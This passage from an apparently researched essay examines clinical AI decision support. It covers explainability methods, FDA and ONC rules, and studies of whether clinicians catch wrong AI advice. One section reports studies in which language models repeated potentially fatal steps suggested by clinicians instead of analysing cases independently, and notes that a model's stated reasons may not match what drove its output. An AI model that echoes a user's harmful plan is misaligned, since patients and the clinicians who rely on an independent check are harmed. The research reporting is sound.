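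In the invented case, the words "no interacting medicines" might lead a careful doctor to wonder how the system knows and ask the man what else he takes, but they might just as easily reassure a busy doctor that someone has already checked. An explanation drawn from the record can't include a fact that the record lacks. If the screen listed only the measurements that most influenced the result, medicines might not appear on it.

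### Knowing the test results, as with a drug

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, used examples like these to argue that medicine has never required a full explanation of everything that works. The argument for AI runs as follows:

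1. Doctors may responsibly prescribe a drug that nobody can fully explain, if good trials show that it helps patients like theirs and they know when not to use it.
2. AI advice resembles such a drug in the ways that matter.
3. Doctors may therefore responsibly follow advice that nobody can fully explain, if good tests support it and they know the model's limits.

London also warned that patients could suffer if hospitals rejected a more accurate system because a less accurate one was easier to explain. A convincing explanation can also mislead. Flecainide suppresses irregular heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to expect it to save lives after a heart attack. A large trial published in 1989 found that it caused deaths instead.

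Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defended a similar version of the performance view. They argued that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque algorithm if there is enough evidence that the algorithm is reliable. But they held that a reliable output doesn't settle what to do, so the doctor still has to deliberate about the patient.

The second premise, that AI advice resembles a drug, has several weaknesses. Apixaban is the same molecule in every hospital, but an AI model may do worse in a new hospital or as the patients change, and its developer may retrain it after approval. Regulators also usually want randomised trials of a new drug, whereas developers test many AI systems on old records. Good results on those records often fail to carry over to real care, according to Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) in *Moving beyond the AI sales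 pitch*. These differences are reasons to test AI locally and repeatedly, but they don't show that clinicians need explanations.

St John's wort raises a harder problem for the analogy. Pharmacologists know a good deal about how the body clears apixaban and many other drugs, so they can warn against taking apixaban with St John's wort without needing a separate trial of every combination. Doctors may not know everything about how a drug works, but they often know enough to predict trouble in a patient unlike those in the trials. Someone who knows only a model's test results can't make that kind of prediction.

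The 97% figure would not help the man with atrial fibrillation and, if anything, would encourage his doctor to accept the advice. A statement of the AI's limits could help him if it was specific. The doctor would learn nothing useful from "performance may vary in some patients", but "reads prescribed medicines only" would be a reason to ask about remedies bought from a shop.

### Relying on the whole system

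Habli and colleagues think a hospital considering AI that spots deteriorating patients should ask whether the product would be safe in use on its own wards. In the sales pitch they imagine, the company instead points to its impressive published accuracy figures, its regulatory approval, the other hospitals already using the product, and the fact that clinicians keep the final decision. Hospitals already identify many deteriorating patients without AI, but this doesn't always lead to more intensive treatment. If the delay comes after the alarm, a more accurate alarm may not help anyone, and staff wouldn't discover this by learning more about the model.

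Their argument about the clinician's position can be put in four steps:

1. Clinicians can accept responsibility for a risk only if they have some understanding of it and control over it.
2. To keep that understanding and control for each patient, they would have to repeat much of the work the AI was meant to save.
3. If they don't repeat the work, they are relying on longer-term trust in the system.
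4. One clinician can't establish that trust while treating a patient, so the hospital has to earn it through selection, design and monitoring.

Habli and colleagues' argument is about who should understand the AI, and they still want clinicians to know enough to question vendors before a purchase. Clinicians might ask, for instance, how well the AI works for patients with several illnesses, because an overall accuracy figure can hide poor results for them. Habli and colleagues also want designers to start with the tasks staff struggle with. Ambulance call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests, and AI that listens for an arrest has not clearly helped in practice. They suggest that AI could clean up poor sound on the line instead. A hospital could look for the weak step in a treatment decision in the same way, although this example is about recognising an emergency.

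The system view gives the best protection in the invented case, if someone has foreseen the problem. The hospital could require a nurse or pharmacist to ask about herbal remedies before a patient starts a drug like apixaban, and the software could withhold its recommendation until someone enters the answer. The prescriber would then need no special knowledge of the model.

Other parts of the system view would help him less. Habli and colleagues are interested in letting AI decide alone when it is highly certain, but the man's record looks ordinary, so the system would probably never refer him. Monitoring would be slow to reveal the problem. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year start apixaban on the system's advice, that ten of them take St John's wort, and that this raises their first-year risk of stroke from 1% to 3%. The hospital would see about one extra stroke every five years, and probably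 nobody would trace it to a missing question.

The fact most likely to have revealed the error is that the system reads only prescribed medicines. A doctor can know this limit without understanding the model's calculations, but someone still has to act on it by asking the patient about other medicines.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

The reasons view also depends on accurate explanations. Many of these explanations come from a separate method applied to the model after it has produced an output.

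Suppose a model puts the chance of serious bleeding at 10% for most patients, and at 30% only for those who are over 75 and also have poor kidney function. A widely used method, based on Shapley values from game theory, divides the extra 20 points among the patient's characteristics. Starting from a younger patient with healthy kidneys, it adds the characteristics in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes:

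| Order | Change from age | Change from kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0 | 20 |
| Kidney function first | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

The screen would then show "age +10, kidney function +10". The arithmetic is correct, but a doctor could easily conclude that age alone adds 10 points, when in this model it adds nothing. The doctor might then overestimate the risk for an 80-year-old with healthy kidneys and withhold a drug the patient needs.

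Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made a broader objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. In one of their examples, from diagnosis, a heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray most influenced a model, but not what the model detected there. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model detected what a radiologist would. Ghassemi and colleagues thought explanations could help developers find faults, but recommended thorough testing as the basis for trusting a system with individual patients. Their position is close to the performance view.

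The same doubt applies to the reasons a language model writes beside a treatment plan. The model produces both by predicting text, and the reasons may not describe what led to the plan.

Rudin (2019) responded to this kind of problem in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, arguing that developers should build models people can read directly. The bleeding model above, for example, gives 30% if the patient is over 75 and has poor kidney function, and 10% otherwise. Because this rule is the whole model, it can't misdescribe how the model works. Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are well-defined measurements.

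*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a readable model of deaths from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the model to choose who could safely go home might have sent patients with asthma away from the care that was keeping them alive. Because the pattern was visible, experts could spot and correct it before anyone used the model.

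That is a strong argument for readable models, though experts caught the problem by examining the model in advance, rather than a doctor catching it while treating a patient. A readable model can still be inaccurate, and it would still lack the information about St John's wort. Developers also can't reduce a large language model to a short list of rules. Later experiments test the reasons view more directly by measuring whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

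### The FDA's independent-review criterion

US law gives developers a reason to let clinicians check the advice. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support has fallen outside the definition of a medical device, and therefore outside the FDA's oversight. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
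3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The agency explained how it interprets these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026. To meet the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers:

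- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- identify the information it needs, how staff should obtain it and why it matters
- describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data and the results
- show relevant facts about the patient with each output, including missing or unexpected values

Most of this information fits the performance view. But the FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example how it matched the patient's details to a guideline's criteria. The agency therefore combines the two views but gives more weight to test results and limits.

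Its examples show how much detail a tool should provide. A tool that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient meets their criteria and indicates missing information. A tool that ranks treatments for depression identifies its users and inputs but fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails, because its developers don't tell clinicians how many of the 100,000 training cases came from each of the ten sites or which variables mattered most for the recommendation.

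Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. A system that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, and the sepsis recommender described earlier would almost certainly be one too. The 2022 version of the guidance put this limit under the third criterion, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm thinks the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and says the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

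Under the fourth criterion, developers may still sell AI that nobody can review, but the FDA oversees it as a device. When clinicians can review the software, the FDA in effect accepts their review in place of its own. This depends on clinicians using the information provided for that review, but the guidance mainly addresses whether they could use it. The FDA adds only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can.

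Software for the man with atrial fibrillation could stay outside FDA oversight if it gave his doctor a ranked list of treatments, which FDA expressly accepts for his condition. If it named only apixaban, FDA would generally forgo oversight only if no other option was clinically appropriate. A list of the software's inputs might prompt his doctor to ask about other remedies. The software probably wouldn't warn about missing values, because the medicines section of his record isn't blank.

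### Federal disclosure rules for health-record vendors

A separate set of US rules required vendors of electronic health records to describe their predictive models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals and doctors need certified products to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. ONC's 2023 rule, HTI-1, applied to tools that learn from training data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that the rule applied regardless of a tool's risk, so it covered tools that the FDA doesn't regulate.

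From January 2025, vendors had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists attributes including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance and the plans for maintaining it. The descriptions had to be in plain language, on the screen or through a link, and had to cover unsuitable uses of the tool, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

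ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, when proposing the change, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

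The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)). ONC said it might return to AI oversight in future rules, possibly including the next set, HTI-6.

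If few clinicians read the disclosures, that is a problem for anyone who expects each prescriber to study a model's test results, but it is a weaker reason to abolish the disclosures. One pharmacist or system lead who read them before a purchase could protect every later patient, even if no doctor read them. ONC would have needed to know how hospitals used the disclosures to choose and monitor tools, as well as how often clinicians looked at them.

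Hospitals can still require vendors to provide the same information by contract, and Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their vendor agreements. A large hospital group may find it easier to negotiate such terms than a rural clinic with one supplier. The FDA's guidance still gives some developers a reason to disclose, and National Law Review notes that anti-discrimination law may also impose duties. But a tool that predicts which patients will be readmitted may now reach a ward without any federal rule requiring its vendor to describe how well it works.

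### What each role would need to know

Hospitals can combine these views by giving different staff different knowledge. A prescriber has to discuss the treatment with the patient, while a nurse may be the first to hear about a remedy from a shop. A pharmacist can recognise the interaction, and a local system lead, the person responsible for the software at that site, can change what it asks for. Applied to a system that recommends drugs, the three views would require roughly the following:

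| Role | Reasons view | Performance view | System view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Which facts led to this recommendation, and how to explain them to the patient | How often the advice is right for similar patients, and which patients and information it doesn't cover | When to use the system, which cases need another person, and how to report a problem |
| Nurse | Why this patient is receiving this drug or dose, well enough to question it | Which observations the system reads, and what happens if they are late or wrong | What to ask the patient before treatment, and who can stop it |
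| Pharmacist | Which medicines, allergies and test results the system took into account | Which interactions and products it doesn't check | Which checks remain the pharmacist's job whatever the system recommends |
| Local system lead | Whether the explanations on the screen match how the model works | Results for each patient group, including local patients, and the effect of each update | Where the whole process fails, how to monitor it, and when to switch the system off |

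## Do clinicians catch wrong treatment advice?

A prescriber can know which patients an AI system handles badly and still approve a wrong dose at the end of a long shift. How often this happens greatly affects who should make treatment decisions. If clinicians correct most bad advice and keep most good advice, their approval protects patients, as defenders of the clinician's role expect. If they miss most errors, or replace good advice with something worse, the case for letting AI make some decisions alone becomes stronger.

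BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. This contradicts an old expectation in informatics that a person and a computer do best together.

### The joint accuracy of a clinician and an AI

Suppose an AI's advice is right in a share *a* of cases. Clinicians make the right final decision in a share *r* of those cases, and in a share *c* of the cases where the advice is wrong. The share of all final decisions that are right is then

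*a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *c*

With *a* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.3, the result is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, slightly below the 0.8 from following the AI every time. Out of 1,000 patients, the clinicians correct the AI's advice for 60 of the 200 for whom it was wrong, but replace good advice with a wrong decision for 80 of the other 800. A low *c* is a sign of over-reliance, and a low *r* is a sign of under-reliance.

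Clinicians improve on the AI only if *c* is greater than *a*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*). If they keep 90% of good advice, this works out as follows:

| Share of advice that is right | Share of wrong advice clinicians must correct to beat the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 10% |
| 80% | More than 40% |
| 90% | More than 90% |
| 95% | Impossible |

Clinicians can easily improve on a mediocre system, but improving on a very good one depends mainly on leaving its good advice alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time and clinicians correct half of its errors, they have to keep more than 97% of its good advice to be right more often than the AI alone.

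The formula counts every error equally, so it can undervalue the clinicians' review. In the example above, they prevent 60 errors and introduce 80. Their review still reduces harm overall if the errors they prevent would have been, on average, more than a third more harmful than the ones they introduce. This could happen if clinicians notice fatal doses more readily than slightly unsuitable ones.

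### Physicians who saw wrong answers about skin disease

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three values. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, with extra questions on diagnosis and treatment. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

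The published counts, which combine all types of question, imply this breakdown of the 736 answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473, of which 467 were right in the end | 48, of which 31 were right in the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which 110 were right in the end | 44, of which none were right in the end |
| Total | 644, of which 577 were right in the end | 92, of which 31 were right in the end |

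So *a* is 0.875, *r* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.34, close to the invented values. CORA helped the physicians a lot, but they would have scored about five points higher if they had copied its answer every time.

When the physician and CORA both started out wrong, the physician never reached the right answer. Physicians who started out right when CORA was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

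Doctors treating sepsis can adjust the AI's plan by giving less fluid than it suggests or adding a drug, whereas someone taking a multiple-choice test can only correct a wrong answer by picking a different one.

### The sepsis experiment

Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to know whether physicians could benefit from a sepsis recommender in complex cases, where its advice is often poor. They publicly registered their plan before the experiment and wrote six case descriptions based on real intensive care patients. One was a 71-year-old man with heart failure and an inflamed gallbladder. He was on a ventilator and two vasopressors, and had received 3 litres of fluid in a day while needing more and more help to breathe.

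For each case, physicians chose one of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. Five sepsis specialists, who had not seen the AI's advice, had already scored every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient, and each patient had between one and four optimal treatments.

The 228 US critical care physicians in the analysis took part in late 2025. Each made decisions on four to six cases, including one without AI. For the other cases, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice:

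- "Recommended Treatment" showed the one treatment with the lowest death rate among similar patients.
- "Options to Consider" showed two or three treatments with low death rates.
- "Options to Avoid" showed the one to three treatments with the highest death rates.

The researchers expected the two lists to leave physicians more room to think for themselves, and so to limit over-reliance.

| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice |
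|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid, but no form of advice led to significantly better or worse results than working unaided. The gap between 56.3% and 47.1% is encouraging, but it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

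The gap also looks smaller in the preregistered analysis, which used the full 7-point scores. There, a single recommendation multiplied the odds of a better-scoring decision by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67). In the analysis of optimal decisions, the figure was 1.69. Sivaraman and colleagues switched to optimal decisions because the result is easier to interpret. They report both analyses, and the same differences are significant in each.

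The formula gives a minimum for how often the physicians corrected wrong advice. The single recommendation was optimal in about 32% of cases. If the physicians made an optimal decision in all of those cases, they must also have done so in at least 36% of the others to reach 56.3% overall. The true figure is probably higher, since they are unlikely to have followed all the good advice.

This is better than always following the AI, but that is a weak comparison because the AI was wrong two times out of three. Physicians working alone also did much better than the AI in these cases, so some of the errors they appeared to catch were ones they would have avoided anyway. The more useful finding is that advice shown as a single recommendation didn't measurably harm their decisions, even though most of it was poor.

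### How physicians adapted poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a treatment "adjacent" if it matched the AI's advice for one and was one step away for the other. For example, if the AI recommended more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor for the woman with heart failure, a doctor could keep the vasopressor and give less fluid. Physicians in the experiment tended instead to accept the fluid plan and change the vasopressor.

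When a single recommendation was good, physicians chose adjacent treatments less often than unaided physicians (21% compared with 49%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (39% compared with 26%). This increase wasn't significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was, which suggests that physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a single recommendation increased by 24 percentage points the share of physicians who chose to give a vasopressor only if fluid failed, although this plan was not among the AI's options.

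They also showed some over-reliance. A single recommendation raised the share who chose exactly the recommended treatment from 8% to 27%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Physicians did well by making small changes partly because, in the cases with poor advice, treatments adjacent to the AI's recommendation were optimal far more often than distant ones. If an AI recommended a litre of fluid for a patient who needed a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid, changing the treatment by one step would not be enough. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result, so it needs confirming in a new experiment.

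The lists had the opposite of the effect the researchers expected. When the AI listed poor options to consider, 18% of physicians who saw the list chose one of them, compared with 2% of unaided physicians. When the AI wrongly listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 16% to 4%.

Physicians' comments suggest a possible reason. One physician who was shown options to consider found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Twenty-three physicians who were shown options to avoid said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Seven physicians said the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Comparing a single plan with their own may take physicians less effort than sorting through several, leaving more attention for the patient, though seven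 comments are weak evidence for this.

### Why the advice was poor in these cases

The researchers chose complex cases because, in their earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, the model's advantage over doctors disappeared for patients with abnormal results across many organ systems.

Nobody gave the model's treatments to these patients, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose real treatment matched the model's advice. At each decision, they multiplied a patient's weight by

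(chance that the model would choose the treatment given) ÷ (chance that doctors would choose it)

If the model would choose a treatment with a probability of 0.9 and doctors with a probability of 0.3, the patient's weight triples. If the probabilities for the next treatment are 0.9 and 0.6, the weight is multiplied by 1.5, to 4.5 times its original value. The researchers then averaged the patients' results using these weights. A patient's score rose by 15 points for leaving hospital alive and fell by 15 for dying, with smaller changes during the stay as organ failure improved or worsened.

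A few patients can end up with enormous weights, so the researchers capped the largest. They also had to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the records, so the method can't correct for unrecorded reasons for a treatment.

The model also did worse when the plausible treatments for a patient differed widely, for example when giving fluid and removing it both seemed reasonable. Its choices for these patients scored an estimated 1.43 points below the doctors', a difference that could be due to chance. The 4.83-point drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

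Its advice also differed from doctors' decisions more often in difficult cases. It matched their vasopressor decision 90.5% of the time overall, but only 74.6% when many treatments were plausible. Doctors would therefore see unexpected advice most often for the patients for whom the advice was least reliable.

This kind of test assumes doctors always follow the advice, which amounts to setting *r* to 1 and *c* to 0. It can identify patients for whom the advice is risky, but only an experiment with doctors can measure how many errors they miss.

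### Good advice that clinicians ignored

An older experiment shows how an accurate system can fail to help when *r* is low. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without AI and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated each antidepressant as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0).

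| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with right advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinicians with AI, overall | 0.356 |
| Simulated AI alone | 0.667 |

With average scores for *r* and *c*, the formula gives ⅔ × 0.384 + ⅓ × 0.299 = 0.356, as Jacobs and colleagues observed. Wrong advice made clinicians' choices significantly worse, but correct advice did not significantly improve them. Clinicians were about equally confident in all three conditions, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the errors.

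The clinicians had some reason to be cautious about the recommendations. The researchers presented each one as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn to trust any particular model. The low scores without AI may also mean that the specialists' preferred drugs differed from those usually prescribed in everyday practice. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those who were not familiar with it at all. Their caution didn't help them, since scores fell slightly as familiarity rose.

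Radiologists have also relied too little on AI in diagnosis. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but access to it didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist wasn't.

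### Language models and management decisions

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a more positive result. The study tested management reasoning, which covers the choice of tests and treatments and often has no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung might arrange an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans if the patient has a short life expectancy.

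Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 US physicians worked through five cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, along with their usual resources, and half had only their usual resources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 out of 100, and the others scored 35.7. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7. Physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, but they still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for time.

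The trial can't show whether physicians caught GPT-4's errors, because the graders gave points for right answers but didn't deduct any for wrong ones. A physician who copied one good suggestion and one harmful one would score as well as a physician who kept only the good one. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7.

Graders rated the answers separately for harm. They judged 4.2% of answers in the GPT-4 group highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% in the other group, and 8.5% moderately likely, compared with 11.4%. Answers that could cause severe harm were about equally common, at 7.7% and 7.5%. At the least, physicians didn't pass on enough bad suggestions to make their answers clearly more dangerous.

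In an earlier diagnosis trial by the same group, GPT-4 hardly helped physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. The researchers suggested that physicians had asked poor questions or dismissed good answers, but didn't test either explanation.

### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

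A hospital can show the AI's advice before or after the clinician forms a plan. Clinicians who see the advice first may be drawn towards it (anchoring), while those who already have a plan may be reluctant to change it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis first with physicians who worked alone first. The study was about diagnosis, but it also scored the next steps that the physicians proposed. All 70 US physicians used a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case, compared its views with the physician's and criticised both. Those who worked alone first recorded their answers, then entered them into the system and revised them.

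| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between physicians who saw the AI first and those who saw it second. But those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect patients most directly. Seeing the AI second raised a physician's score on these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

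These results slightly favour showing the AI's advice first, at least when the AI is as accurate as this one. With an inaccurate AI, the same openness to its advice could do harm. Asking clinicians to decide first, however, gives the hospital a record of what they would have done without the AI's advice. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether the AI caused a wrong decision or contributed to a right one.

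A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases for overlap between the physician's and the AI's lists of diagnoses. The AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had seen the physician's answers. A physician might take this overlap as independent confirmation when the AI was partly repeating what it had been given.

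### Clinicians who mislead the AI

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases and simulated clinicians. Most of their measures concern diagnosis. In one condition, the clinician's notes left out the right diagnosis and proposed plausible but potentially harmful next steps. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

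The models often repeated the harmful steps anyway. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting 11%. When the notes included the right diagnosis, the models were on average 20 percentage points more likely to include it too, though some of this increase was probably also repetition.

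An invented example shows why this weakens a second opinion. Suppose a doctor's first plan is wrong for 30 patients out of 100, and an AI that hasn't seen the plan is right 80% of the time in every group. Compare it with an AI that has seen the plan and leans towards it:

| | Doctor's plan right (70 patients) | Doctor's plan wrong (30 patients) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that hasn't seen the plan | 56 | 24 | 80 |
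| AI that has seen the plan | 63 | 18 | 81 |

The second AI is slightly more accurate overall, but among patients whose doctor chose the wrong treatment, it recommends the right one for six fewer. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would choose the AI that is worse at catching doctors' mistakes.

Lopez and colleagues reduced the problem by running each model 20 times and keeping only the harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by having the AI prepare its advice from the record alone and hiding that advice until the doctor has entered a plan. But the AI would then miss useful facts that only the doctor knows, so the doctor might want to give it their findings without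 their conclusions.

Software can also check a clinician's decisions instead of proposing a plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes such a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It runs in the background when clinicians record a diagnosis or treatment, and shows green if it finds nothing to change, yellow if it has advice, and red if the clinician must review the decision. The study covered 39,849 visits. According to UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, OpenAI funded the study and the paper had not completed peer review.

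### A trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics that some of Penda's staff also worked on. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians, to use the electronic record with or without help from a language model. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who joined the trial. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

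Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with AI and 2.0% of visits without it, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The difference was not significant. Officers with AI wrote better treatment plans in the visits that reviewers examined, and an independent review found no sign that the AI harmed patients.

Few treatments failed, which may be why better plans didn't change the results. These rates imply about 200 failures in the trial. If the groups were about equal in size and the AI had prevented one failure in ten, its group would have had about ten fewer failures, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. epocrates reports that a trial in a similar setting would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit. Many primary care patients also recover no matter which treatment they receive, so a better plan may make no difference within two weeks.

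The trial measured the combined effect of the AI and the officers. It had no group treated by AI alone, and treatment failure rates can't show how often the officers rejected wrong advice. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

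### Why the results differ

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a review in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the design of the study. The experiments above vary in the same ways. Each uses its own scoring, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

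| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, sepsis, single recommendation | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | 0.357 | 0.667 | 0.356 |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% |

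Clinicians outscored the AI only in the sepsis experiment, where its advice was worst. In the other four experiments, the AI alone scored highest, but its lead over clinicians with AI was too small to be reliable in two of them (Goh and colleagues; Everett and colleagues). Jacobs and colleagues had set their AI's accuracy in advance.

Case difficulty explains part of this pattern. Sivaraman and colleagues chose patients for whom their model was likely to do badly, so physicians had plenty to correct. In routine cases, the model would probably be right more often, so changing its advice would be more likely to make things worse. The sepsis result therefore supports having clinicians review complex cases much more than it supports having them review every dose.

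Physicians may be more useful as a check on doses and volumes than on the choice of drug, although no experiment here compared the two directly. A doctor who doubts advice about how much fluid to give can move part of the way towards it, but one who doubts a recommended antidepressant has to replace it entirely and needs to know a better one.

The format of the advice had a clear effect in the sepsis study, but it doesn't fully explain the differences between studies. Jacobs and colleagues also highlighted one recommendation, above a list of five options, and their clinicians hardly benefited. The order of work may also matter. Chanda and colleagues' physicians made their own decisions before seeing the AI's answer, whereas the sepsis physicians saw the advice along with the case, so we can't tell which of them changed their minds.

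Clinicians are probably less alert at work than they appear to be in studies using written cases. The sepsis physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each decision, with the important findings laid out for them and no interruptions. They also saw wrong advice often enough to stay suspicious. Doctors using a more reliable system might not stay as suspicious.

In real care, unlike in a written case, a doctor can also start a treatment and watch how the patient responds. The doctor treating the woman with heart failure could give 250 mL of the recommended litre, listen to her lungs and stop if she became more breathless. This would limit the harm from wrong advice even if the doctor hadn't recognised it as wrong, but it wouldn't work for an operation or a single large dose.

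## Do explanations and training improve the use of AI advice?

To help clinicians catch more errors, developers can add an explanation to each recommendation, and hospitals can teach staff about a system before they use it. Researchers have tested both, but many of their studies measure how closely clinicians follow the AI. Clinicians who follow it more closely may also follow more of its mistakes.

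### More use and better use

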